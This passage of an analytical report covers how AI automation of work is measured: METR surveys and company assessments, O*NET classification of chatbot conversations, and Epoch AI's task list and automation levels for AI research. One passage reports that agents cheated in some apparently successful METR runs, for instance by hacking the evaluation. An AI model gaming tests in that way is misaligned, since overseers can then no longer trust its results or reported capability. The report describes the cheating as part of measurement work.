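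The median answer for speed was 3 times, and the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR designed two of the value questions to have roughly reciprocal answers, but the results differed meaningfully. METR also asked the same question about different years, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

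METR uses an invented case to show why a speed-up figure can mislead. Someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI does not speed up the rest of their work, the average speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times. But the person might never have built the site without AI, and it may add little value.

Any summary of task ratings requires the same choice of weights. Weighting tasks by how people spend their time now that they have AI includes the website and gives 3.9, while weighting them by how people would have spent the week without AI excludes it and gives 1. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may have had the with-AI mix of tasks in mind, which would inflate their estimates. Two companies that used identical task names but different weights could report very different gains for the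 same work.

METR does not treat its results as measurements of true productivity. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, compared with a far higher share of its own staff and their networks. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for anomalous answers. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, which it tentatively attributes to their knowledge of earlier overestimates.

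Respondents also told METR how they divided their working time among activities and how much they used AI for each. This is close to the information needed for a task vocabulary, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse it fully and published no AI ratings by task. It wants to repeat the exercise inside major AI companies, using the same questions at each. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge gains more soberly than the people doing the work.

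### What METR found at four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also supplied non-public information on matters METR could not test from outside: the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and trends in the pace of progress. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and examined each company as a whole rather than a single model at its release.

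METR writes in the *Progress Report* that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR's examples are rewriting existing programs, finding security flaws and making code more efficient. Agents did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would act.

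METR based these findings on the companies' information, public accounts of real-world performance, six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from breaking into METR's own computer systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. These tasks suit automated checking because the agent can compare its program's output with the original's.

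METR found that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, for example by hacking the evaluation. A company that counted every passed test as a completed task would have reported higher capability than METR did.

The weakness in strategic judgement fits the earlier view of Anthropic's staff that Opus 4.6 lacked taste and struggled to revise plans when it received new information. It also fits OpenAI's finding that high-level planning accounted for very little of its agents' output. But METR tested models on challenges, while Anthropic asked staff for their opinions and OpenAI sorted text by type of work. An agent might plan a cyberattack badly and still choose sensible experiments, so the agreement is at most suggestive evidence of a shared weakness.

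### Comparisons between the companies

METR's finding that agents did significant engineering work applies to the AI companies as a group. It does not show whether agents did more of the work at Google than at Meta, or whether "significant" meant half of the engineering at one company and a tenth at another. If all four companies had rated the same list of engineering tasks for the same four weeks, with common rules on evidence, METR could have compared them task by task. Epoch AI has suggested that its own list could standardise such reports.

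For the finding about strategic judgement, METR could test the shared models itself, so it did not depend on the companies' wording to compare what the models could do. A common list could still have divided "strategic judgement" into narrower tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run or deciding when to abandon a project, so that readers could see whether every company's model failed at the same ones. However, these tasks rarely have an answer that someone can check quickly, and raters would probably disagree about them more often than about whether a program runs.

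A third comparison concerns the pace of progress, on which all four companies supplied information. Measures of pace can be specific to one company. The plots in Anthropic's February report addressed, among other questions, how much more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. Another company might track the time between releases or its researchers' output. A task list would not make these measures comparable, because pace is a property of the whole company. The companies would need a common definition of pace and a common baseline year, as they would for their thresholds.

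Missing terms were one of several obstacles, and the report does not establish that they were the main one. METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to its conclusions. Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of that information. METR did not need their approval for the public report itself, so it had more independence than in its review of Anthropic. Even with perfectly matched task ratings, METR might not have published them by company, or a company might have withheld them.

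METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Such a standard could require every company to rate the same tasks over the same period. If the companies still refused to be named alongside their ratings, METR could publish the lowest and highest rating for each task. Readers would then know how far the companies differ, though not which had automated the most.

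## O*NET in the usage reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each sorted large samples of chatbot conversations by O\*NET, the US occupational database. They studied the use of AI across the whole economy, not its role in AI research. Together, their studies are the largest trial of a shared task vocabulary so far. The companies' figures agree only weakly with one another and with a survey that asked workers about the same tasks.

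### How O\*NET divides work

O\*NET describes about 1,000 occupations through nearly 20,000 job-specific task statements. In surveys, workers in each occupation suggest tasks and rate their importance (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). The statements can be long and technical. One, for example, describes checking the spacing and position of page elements with a printer's ruler or layout software.

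O\*NET groups tasks under 2,040 detailed work activities, each of which several occupations can share. The task with the printer's ruler falls under "Proofread documents, records, or other files to ensure accuracy." The detailed activities are grouped into 332 intermediate activities, then into 37 general ones and 9 broad ones. Each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, but a task can link to several detailed activities, so there is often more than one path from a task to the higher levels.

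Many O\*NET entries combine an action with the purpose it serves in a particular job. For most occupations, for example, O\*NET does not list editing separately because it is part of a larger task, such as drafting legal documents or writing up research. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists "Edit written materials or documents", although far more people edit at work.

### How each company classifies chats

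Anthropic's first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), used one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of the Claude.ai chatbot from December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers arranged O\*NET's task statements in a tree of broader and narrower groups. For each conversation, a Claude model worked down the tree to the single task that fitted best. The results were similar when the researchers allowed several tasks per conversation.

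They then added up the tasks by occupation. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations. About 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% had it in at least three quarters. A task counted as used if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, which is a low threshold in a sample of one million.

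These figures don't show who was asking. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals. Handa and colleagues warn that a request for a basic omelette recipe does not show that the user is an expert cook.

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers chose the 332 intermediate activities as labels because these apply across occupations, and they gave each conversation every label that matched.

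They also labelled the user's goal separately from the AI's action. If someone asks how to fix a dishwasher, the goal is to repair equipment and the AI's action is to explain how. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first summarised the goal and the action in the style of an O\*NET activity, with four rewordings of each. Software ranked all 332 activities by how close they were in meaning to these summaries. GPT-4o then went down the ranking in batches of 20 and labelled each activity as a match or not.

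The average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's side. In 40% of conversations, the two sides had no activity in common. A study that recorded only what the AI did would therefore often describe the same conversation differently from one that recorded what the person wanted.

Tomlinson and colleagues checked the labels against human ratings of 195 conversations, measuring agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but that is easy to reach when almost every answer is "no". Two people who each picked three of the 332 activities at random would agree on about 98% of the yes-or-no decisions. The researchers attribute the disagreement to unclear boundaries between activities and say many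 cases have no clear right answer. A better model would not remove that difficulty, since people also disagree.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, counted single messages instead of whole conversations. According to Bick and colleagues, the paper assigned each message to one intermediate activity, with the ten preceding messages as context. OpenAI's second study, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), used more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users. A model chose an intermediate activity for each message, then a detailed activity from within it or from one of the five most similar intermediate activities. OpenAI also knew these users' occupations from the role or department they had stated in a ChatGPT Business account.

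| Study | Unit counted | O\*NET level | Labels per unit | User's occupation known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues (Anthropic) | Whole conversation | Job-specific tasks | One | No |
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Microsoft) | Whole conversation | Intermediate activities | All that match, for goal and action separately | No |
| Chatterji and colleagues (OpenAI) | Message | Intermediate activities | One | No |
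| Chin and Richmond (OpenAI) | Message | Intermediate, then detailed activities | One | Yes |

The companies also used different releases of O\*NET. Anthropic's public data use release 20.1 and Microsoft's use release 29.0. Google published a similar study of its Gemini products in 2026, but Bick and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because Google has not released the figures for each task.

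### Anthropic's five added measures

An O\*NET label does not show how hard a piece of work was or how much of it the AI did. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) therefore added five "primitives" to its *Economic Index*, the series of reports that began with the study by Handa and colleagues. The primitives are task complexity, the skills of the user and the AI, purpose (work, coursework or personal), the AI's autonomy, and task success.

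A Claude model estimates all five by answering set questions about each transcript, such as how long the task would take a skilled person without AI and whether the user could have done it alone. Autonomy, rated from 1 to 5, is the degree to which the user leaves decisions to Claude. Anthropic distinguishes it from automation, which in these reports means that Claude carries out a request with little back-and-forth. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but involves little autonomy, because Claude has few decisions to make.

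Anthropic applied the measures to one million Claude.ai conversations and one million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The conversations and records date from 13 to 20 November 2025. The table compares two groups of requests on Claude.ai.

| Claude's estimate | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|
| Time a skilled person would need without AI | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
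| User could have done it alone | 82% | 96% |
| Request was for work | 64% | 17% |
| Autonomy (1 to 5) | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Claude succeeded | 61% | 78% |

The equal autonomy scores may be accurate, or the scale may be too coarse to separate the two kinds of work. Anthropic checked the new classifiers against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts and claims only "directional accuracy". This supports the finding that software requests succeed less often than personal ones, but not the precise figure of 61% for software.

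The measures also depend on how much of an exchange the classifier is given. Claude's estimated success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% in the API data. Anthropic suggests the rate is higher on Claude.ai because people there can clarify and correct as they go. The classifier may also have missed later successes in the API data, because each record contains only one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session.

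Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users simply handed over a task fell from 39% in August 2025 to 32% in November. Between the two reports, Anthropic added product features that may have encouraged collaboration and also replaced the model that classified the conversations. It had found earlier that changing the classifier usually has a modest effect, so most of the drop is probably real, but the report doesn't separate the two causes.

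Anthropic's later reports scored whole occupations by their exposure to AI, as Tomlinson and colleagues had already done for Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released data on business customers, whom their first studies left out.

### A survey of workers on the same tasks

Bick and colleagues asked workers directly, by adding questions about tasks to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They ran the questions in four waves, in August and November 2025 and in February and May 2026. Each wave had about 5,000 respondents, including people without jobs. They weighted the answers so that the sample matched official statistics on demographics, employment and occupation.

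The list of 2,040 activities was too long to ask each person about, so the survey used their occupation to shorten it. Respondents typed in their job and could choose from suggestions based on more than 40,000 titles. About 40% of workers chose one, and most of the others picked from occupations that a matching program proposed. The survey then showed each worker the ten most important detailed activities for that occupation. Workers ticked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average. Those who used generative AI at work then ticked the ones they regularly used it for.

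With these answers, Bick and colleagues calculated an adoption rate for each task, which is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it. This rate can't be calculated from chat logs, because they contain no information about people who don't use the product. The highest rate was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. About two in five tasks had a rate above 20%, while tasks such as driving trucks and collecting biological specimens from patients had a rate of zero. So even people who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI for it.

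The rates were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 between waves. They could still be inaccurate, since people could make the same mistake every quarter. Respondents may overlook AI built into other software. The survey also omits tasks outside an occupation's top ten and does not record how long anyone spends on a task.

### The comparison with chat logs

Bick and colleagues compared the survey with the companies' data by converting all four sources into shares of AI use across the 332 intermediate activities. For Microsoft, they used the labels for the user's goal. The first two columns of figures in the table both cover these activities, but the second compares only how they rank, from most to least common.

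| Pair of sources | 332 activities, by share | 332 activities, by rank | 37 activities, by share | 9 activities, by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
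| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

At the intermediate level, every correlation between shares is below 0.4, but the rank correlations between pairs of companies are higher, from 0.62 to 0.69. The companies therefore agree reasonably well on which activities are common and disagree mainly about the shares of the most common ones. When Bick and colleagues added up the squared differences between the survey and each company, a single activity accounted for 50% to 64% of the total.

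Chat use is also much more concentrated. The ten largest activities account for 53% of use in OpenAI's data, 46% in Anthropic's and 61% in Microsoft's, but only 22% in the survey. These shares depend on how broad the categories are. Anthropic reports that the ten largest tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, but it was counting job-specific tasks, which are far narrower than intermediate activities.

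The largest activity differs from source to source.

| Intermediate activity (title shortened) | Workers whose occupation includes it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 2.4% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Designing computer systems | 11.5% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Gathering information | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

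The most common activities in the chat data are basic actions that people in many jobs perform, while the most common activity in the survey is a broad responsibility that can include planning, analysis and writing. Bick and colleagues say this is because chats rarely include the user's occupation and purpose, which a classifier needs to assign a chat to the right O\*NET entry.

### One editing request

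Suppose a lawyer is working on a legal document. She pastes two paragraphs of background facts into a chatbot and asks for a shorter version, without mentioning her job or the document.

In the survey, she would see ten activities for lawyers. If one of them was preparing legal documents, she would tick it and report using AI for it. Her request would then count as legal drafting.

OpenAI's method (Chatterji and colleagues) would probably put the lawyer's message under "Edit written materials or documents". If she sent four follow-up messages about the wording, OpenAI's count would rise by five. Anthropic would count the whole conversation once and assign it to one job-specific task, probably one listed for editors or writers. Her request would then raise the total for media occupations when Anthropic adds up tasks by occupation. Microsoft's method might match her goal to both editing and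 another writing activity, and count half of the conversation toward each.

In Chin and Richmond's study, OpenAI would know that she works in a legal department. But the model that labels her message is given only the conversation, so it would probably label the message as editing again. Because the researchers manually classified editing as "generic", the message would then not count as legal work or as work from another occupation.

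These labels are all defensible. The chat classifiers correctly identify what the AI did but miss what the work was for, and the survey does the reverse. The survey is therefore not a standard for judging the accuracy of the companies' figures. Its 0.1% figure for editing greatly underestimates how often people use AI to edit, because most workers never saw editing on their list.

The error becomes more serious when researchers use chats to estimate AI use by occupation, as Handa and colleagues did. Bick and colleagues name four labour-market studies that used such estimates to measure exposure to AI, and think the estimates are probably inaccurate. Microsoft's occupational scores are less sensitive to this error because any activity above 0.05% of use counts as covered. Editing, for example, would count equally at 2% or 15%. An activity could still fall below the cut-off if the classifier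 put most of its chats in a generic category. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses Microsoft's scores in its own AI exposure categories.

### Other reasons for the differences

Occupation was hidden from all three classifiers, so its absence cannot fully explain why the companies' results disagree. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in use. Tomlinson and colleagues note that ChatGPT is used more for writing and Claude more for coding and mathematics. Even accurate reports on different products would differ, so a low correlation between two companies' results is not in itself evidence of a faulty vocabulary.

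A task's share of usage also depends on whether a report counts messages or conversations. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about task *t* as *C*ₜ = *ω*ₜ*a*ₜ*n*ₜ, where *ω*ₜ is the task's share of all work, *a*ₜ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *n*ₜ is the number of chats needed each time. If two tasks are equally common and have the same adoption rate, but one takes ten messages and the other two, the first will have five times the second's share of messages, though their shares of conversations could be equal.

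Each platform's users also differ from the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that measures based on one platform combine how suitable AI is for an occupation's tasks with how many people from that occupation use the platform. If programmers favour Claude, programming will look more exposed to AI in Anthropic's data even if AI is equally useful to accountants. Yin and Ogut reweight the data to match the workforce, but this cannot settle the exact value, so they calculate a range.

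AI products also changed greatly between Microsoft's conversations, which date from 2024, and the survey's last wave, in May 2026. For Anthropic, Bick and colleagues used a data release of March 2025, although Anthropic published newer data with its January 2026 report. They also had to build a crosswalk (a table that translates one set of categories into another), because Anthropic publishes job-specific tasks rather than intermediate activities. If a task linked to two detailed activities, each received half of the task's share, even if nearly all the chats concerned only one of them.

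Bick and colleagues do not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from differences between user groups. Their explanation for the large generic categories is convincing because it predicts which activities will be too large, and the data match that prediction. It explains the low correlations less completely, because products, units, dates and the crosswalk may all have contributed to them.

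### Broader activities, known occupations and finer lists

Bick and colleagues suggest classifying chats by basic activities, such as writing, instead of by detailed O\*NET entries. A classifier can recognise writing without knowing the writer's job. Earlier waves of their survey asked about these basic activities, and writing was the most common use of AI, in line with OpenAI's chat data.

Merging O\*NET's 332 activities into 9 raises the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage figures from 0.38 to 0.94 but lowers the correlation between Anthropic's and Microsoft's from 0.08 to 0.04. With only nine categories, one or two large ones can determine the correlation. Broad categories also put routine and difficult work together, which makes it harder to tell what AI can take over. Even O\*NET's detailed entries are too coarse to separate the tasks of AI research, for which Epoch AI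 wrote its own list.

Linking chats to users' occupations seems a more direct remedy. Chin and Richmond divided users into eight groups, including sales, finance and engineering, and compared each message with the O\*NET activities of the user's group. They found that 61.5% of messages were generic, 21.8% matched the user's occupation and 16.8% matched another. Of the messages that weren't generic, 43.5% matched another occupation. They conclude that AI may be broadening people's roles.

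This conclusion is less certain because they added the occupation only after the model had chosen an activity, so the label may describe the action and not its purpose. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to analyse data for a research project. This would count as research under O\*NET, but a classifier may choose a data-analysis task that O\*NET does not list for professors. In OpenAI's study, "Calculate financial data" was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups outside finance. A salesperson who works out a discount may be doing ordinary sales work, but the message could be counted as finance.

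Chin and Richmond reduce such errors by treating an activity as part of an occupation if it is close enough in meaning to one on the occupation's list, and by setting widely shared activities aside as generic. Part of the 43.5% could still come from labeling errors. OpenAI could give the classifier the user's occupation from the start, but then the classifier might label a salesperson's messages as sales too readily and hide real changes in who does what. A study of such changes would need independent evidence of purpose, such as asking a sample of users what they were working on.

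In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) found that O\*NET's tasks often combine several activities, which makes it hard to tell which part of a task is relevant in a given case. They split the tasks into 15,989 "atomic" activities, such as "Select method", and arranged these in families under three headings: acting on information, acting on physical objects, and interacting. The resulting ontology (a formal map of the activities and how they relate) has 39,603 entries, including the original O\*NET tasks.

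This structure suits the lawyer's request better than O\*NET does, because it can record an action such as editing separately from the larger tasks that contain it. But it can't be used to identify which larger task she was working on. It may also be harder to apply consistently. Microsoft's raters reached only moderate agreement with 332 choices, and narrower entries would give raters more boundaries to disagree about. Cai and colleagues tested their ontology on descriptions of 13,275 AI applications and on data about robots, not on conversations. An application's description usually includes its purpose, which is often missing from a chat.

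### Common rules for data releases

Companies could make their reports more comparable without replacing O\*NET. Handa and colleagues hoped that more organisations would share usage data, and several now do, but each publishes in its own form. The differences between the existing studies indicate what a standard release would need to contain:

- the O\*NET release and level, with shares for the intermediate activities in every case, so that outsiders don't have to build a crosswalk;
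- counts of both messages and conversations;
- the dates, the countries and the types of account, with business customers shown separately;
- the rule for chats that match several activities, and whether the labels describe the user's goal or the AI's action;
- the model that did the classifying, and its agreement with human raters.

Most of this would take the companies little extra work, since they must already have the information. Data on business use is more sensitive, because customers may not want their activities analysed even in aggregate, and a company may not want competitors to learn where its product sells. Smaller categories also raise privacy risks, which is why Anthropic hides tasks with few conversations. Every company would need to set the same minimum number of conversations, or rare tasks would be missing from some reports but not others.

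Even with a standard format, readers couldn't tell whether two companies' classifiers work alike. The companies could find out by running them on the same public collection of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat. The users, dates and requests would then be identical, so any differences in the resulting shares would come from the classifiers and their instructions. Human raters should also label a sample, though their labels may not settle every disagreement. When researchers had people judge whether the AI had completed the user's task in WildChat conversations, agreement between the raters was low (kappa = 0.25).

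## Epoch AI's task list for AI research and development

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a task list for AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter on 17 June 2026. They divided the research work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated AI's part in each from 0 to 5. The full list is in a companion document, which they call the main product of their work. Epoch AI notes that posts in the newsletter represent only their authors' views, so the list is not an official Epoch AI standard.

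Epoch AI wanted a better basis for forecasting when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, which many experts think would greatly speed up AI progress. Forecasters usually extend a trend in something easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks in METR's tests. These trends leave out much of the job. Adapting a small, old model to a new purpose makes a good test task, but a researcher may have to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear measure of success. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had also concluded that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was not enough to measure the automation of AI research.

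### Why O\*NET is too coarse

O\*NET's closest match to a researcher at a frontier company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Denain, Kwon and Ho object that almost everything an AI engineer does involves software. Correcting a typo in a script and spending a week finding out why a training run keeps failing would both match this task, so readers would learn very little from a report that AI does most of it.

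O\*NET has no entries more detailed than tasks, as Epoch AI noted in an earlier review of automation research. Broad entries were less of a problem for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft when they sorted chats from the whole economy. Denain, Kwon and Ho don't blame O\*NET's designers, who had to cover every kind of work in the United States and began before large language models existed. A list for one kind of employer can be much more detailed.

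### From the research cycle to a single task

Epoch AI compiled the tasks through a literature review and brainstorming, then grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an entry in an online vocabulary, lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category is divided into subcategories of tasks, with descriptions and concrete examples.

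Every category also has inputs and outputs. For Run, the fourth category, the input could be a benchmark with all its supporting software, and the output the final results. Run has three subcategories, again with their own inputs and outputs:

- **4.1 Monitoring runs:** watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems as they appear, and getting the run back on course.
- **4.2 Hardware infrastructure operations:** keeping large groups of computers healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults.
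- **4.3 Inference reliability engineering:** keeping the systems that serve finished models to users stable and fast.

Inputs and outputs help define where a task starts and ends, but some work still falls under two headings. If a faulty chip stops a training run, the engineer who restarts it is both restoring a run (4.1) and recovering a computer cluster (4.2). Two companies could classify the same repair differently while both following the definitions. The paper says that a future version should have less overlap between tasks and fewer gaps.

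Epoch AI considered arranging the list by stage of model development: pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of data), post-training (later training that shapes how the model behaves) and inference (running the finished model). It decided against this because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear in several stages and others would fit none of them well, though it still thinks such a list could work. The arrangement it chose makes it harder to see whether AI contributes more to pre-training or to post-training, since code for both goes under the same task. A developer could keep that information by also recording the stage of each case.

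### When to split a task

Epoch AI splits a task whenever its parts "would plausibly be automated at very different times". For example, a simple program monitoring a training run can raise an alert when the model's errors suddenly increase, but deciding whether to return to an earlier saved version, change the settings or carry on requires a judgement about the cause. If AI handled every alert and none of the decisions, a single rating for monitoring would fall somewhere in the middle and describe neither part.

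The rule depends on a forecast, so expectations about what will be hard for AI affect how the list divides work into tasks. If two parts of a task are expected to be automated together but are automated years apart, someone will have to split the task, and its old ratings will not fit either part.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI's abilities surge on small sets of tasks ("crashing waves") or improve more smoothly across many tasks at once ("rising tides"). They found little evidence of crashing waves in more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, which covered over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. Smooth improvement might make fine splitting less important, but the rule would still be useful because AI would still become able to do some tasks years before others. The results are also preliminary, and the tasks are broad ones from the wider economy, so they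 could hide a surge in one part of a task.

Denain, Kwon and Ho split tasks more finely where the work needs research "taste", meaning judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. They did this because people seem to disagree about such tasks, and separate ratings would show exactly where. Their example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe.

However, finer splitting also changes the share of tasks counted as automated. Suppose a list has 60 tasks and AI leads 15 of them, or 25%. Splitting five of the remaining tasks into three each would lengthen the list to 70 tasks and lower the share to 21%, even though the work is the same. An unweighted share therefore partly reflects how finely Epoch AI divided the tasks it found most interesting.

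### Eight researchers' accounts from 2024

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. The UK AI Safety Institute funded the interviews. Four interviewees had experience developing large language models at frontier companies or developing leading open-source models. The group's work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other work.

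The 2026 categories are similar to Owen's but not identical. Owen put engineering and debugging under designing experiments, while the new list has a Build category. No new category name corresponds to studying other work, which seven of the eight participants mentioned. Denain, Kwon and Ho write that earlier work inspired their categories, and they thank Owen for his feedback.

The 2024 list already had a separate entry for monitoring training runs, which covered detecting problems in the computing cluster, resolving errors and checking logs. Owen classed this work as easier to automate because it is often repetitive, though it may require high reliability. Participants who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those involved in large ones described it as a significant challenge. Task weights based on staff hours at a company that trains very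 large models would therefore be wrong for a small research group.

The interviews also support dividing some tasks further. Six participants stressed that bugs vary greatly in difficulty, and three thought that a bug with an explicit error message might be easier to fix than code that runs but gives the wrong result. Under the 2026 splitting rule, fixing these two kinds of bug would probably count as two tasks.

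Participants disagreed about a task's importance even when it was described precisely. Owen showed them a test in which an AI agent had to replace one component of an existing model with a more efficient version, train the model further and measure the result. One participant said that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both may have been right about their own jobs, since the first had spent at least a month on variants of that component.

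Participants also made predictions for the next five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Two others expected only a modest effect on research, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four expected useful assistance but little full automation. All eight thought automation would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and extend later to hypotheses and the analysis of results.

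Two years later, the predicted order looks more accurate than the cautious predictions about speed. OpenAI's agents could do hours-long research tasks by 2026, but very little of their output was high-level planning.

### The six automation levels

Denain, Kwon and Ho rated every task on the following scale, now often written AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
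| 0 | Not used | None | Does the whole task |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | Does the task in the same way as before |
| 2 | Assists | Makes parts of the task meaningfully faster or better | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes decisions and puts the pieces together |
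| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or no involvement |

The scale combines several kinds of claim. Level 0 is about use, level 2 depends partly on uplift, and levels 3 to 5 are mainly about autonomy. Epoch AI describes its ratings as its view of how much current AIs automate each task, which could mean either capability or use. If a model could lead a task but company policy reserves it for people, a rater could justify either a 4 or a 0.

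The scale also leaves out some effects of AI. Epoch AI's earlier review distinguished full automation, partial automation and deskilling, in which technology lets less skilled people do a task. If a new employee with an AI assistant could monitor a run that used to require a senior engineer, that would be a big change for the company, but the task might stay at level 2. The scale doesn't measure quality either, so AI could lead a task and do it worse than a person would.

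### One training run, two ratings

Raters are likely to have the most trouble separating levels 3 and 4. In an invented case under "monitoring runs", an engineer asks an AI agent to keep a training run stable overnight. At 3 a.m. the model's errors suddenly increase. The agent searches the logs, traces the problem to a batch of corrupted data, and proposes restarting from the last saved version without that batch and making the model learn more slowly from then on. The engineer reads the message, accepts the restart, rejects the slower learning and goes back to sleep. The agent restarts the run and checks that it is stable.

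One rater gives this level 4 because the engineer made a high-level request, the agent did most of the task from start to finish, and the engineer corrected one point and approved the rest. Another rater gives it level 3 because the agent did a large chunk of the work but the engineer made both important decisions. The raters agree on the facts but differ on whether the engineer's reply counts as approving output (level 4) or making decisions (level 3), and the wording of the scale supports both readings.

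A more specific rule would settle this case. For example, a task could be rated level 4 if the person only accepted or rejected complete proposals, and level 3 if the person had to supply a missing step. The engineer's night would then count as level 4. Raters would also need to know whether to rate each alert or the whole run. If the agent resolved 37 of 40 alerts alone and the engineer had to direct the other three closely, rating each alert would make the work look almost autonomous. The whole run might still be rated level 3, particularly if one of those three alerts could have ruined it.

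Approval can also become a formality. If an engineer accepts every proposal within two seconds, the task is nominally at level 4 but in practice close to level 5. Recording how often people change or reject proposals would help, although a low rate could mean either that the agent is good or that nobody is checking.

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 matters in practice because Anthropic, the first company to use the scale, chose the share of its work at level 4 as a headline figure (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

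### Model cards, surveys, logs and benchmarks

Epoch AI suggests that developers use the list in model cards to summarise where AI does and doesn't help with research. A card could then state a level for "monitoring runs" in place of the current general remark about research capabilities. Epoch AI acknowledges that even with a perfect list, developers would still have to measure how AI performs on each task.

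They also propose surveys that ask researchers how much uplift they get on each task. This would avoid the vagueness of Anthropic's question about replacing an entire entry-level researcher. Few employees would answer carefully about more than sixty tasks, but a company could show people only the tasks they do, much as Bick and colleagues showed each worker ten activities. The surveys would still need the larger samples and finer answer options that METR recommended to Anthropic.

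The authors imagine sorting internal logs into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". They compare this to Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving system for studying how people use its models. Unlike the researchers who sorted public chats, a company can find out who made a request and which project it belonged to. But logs may miss some of the work, since researchers may decide on the next experiment over lunch.

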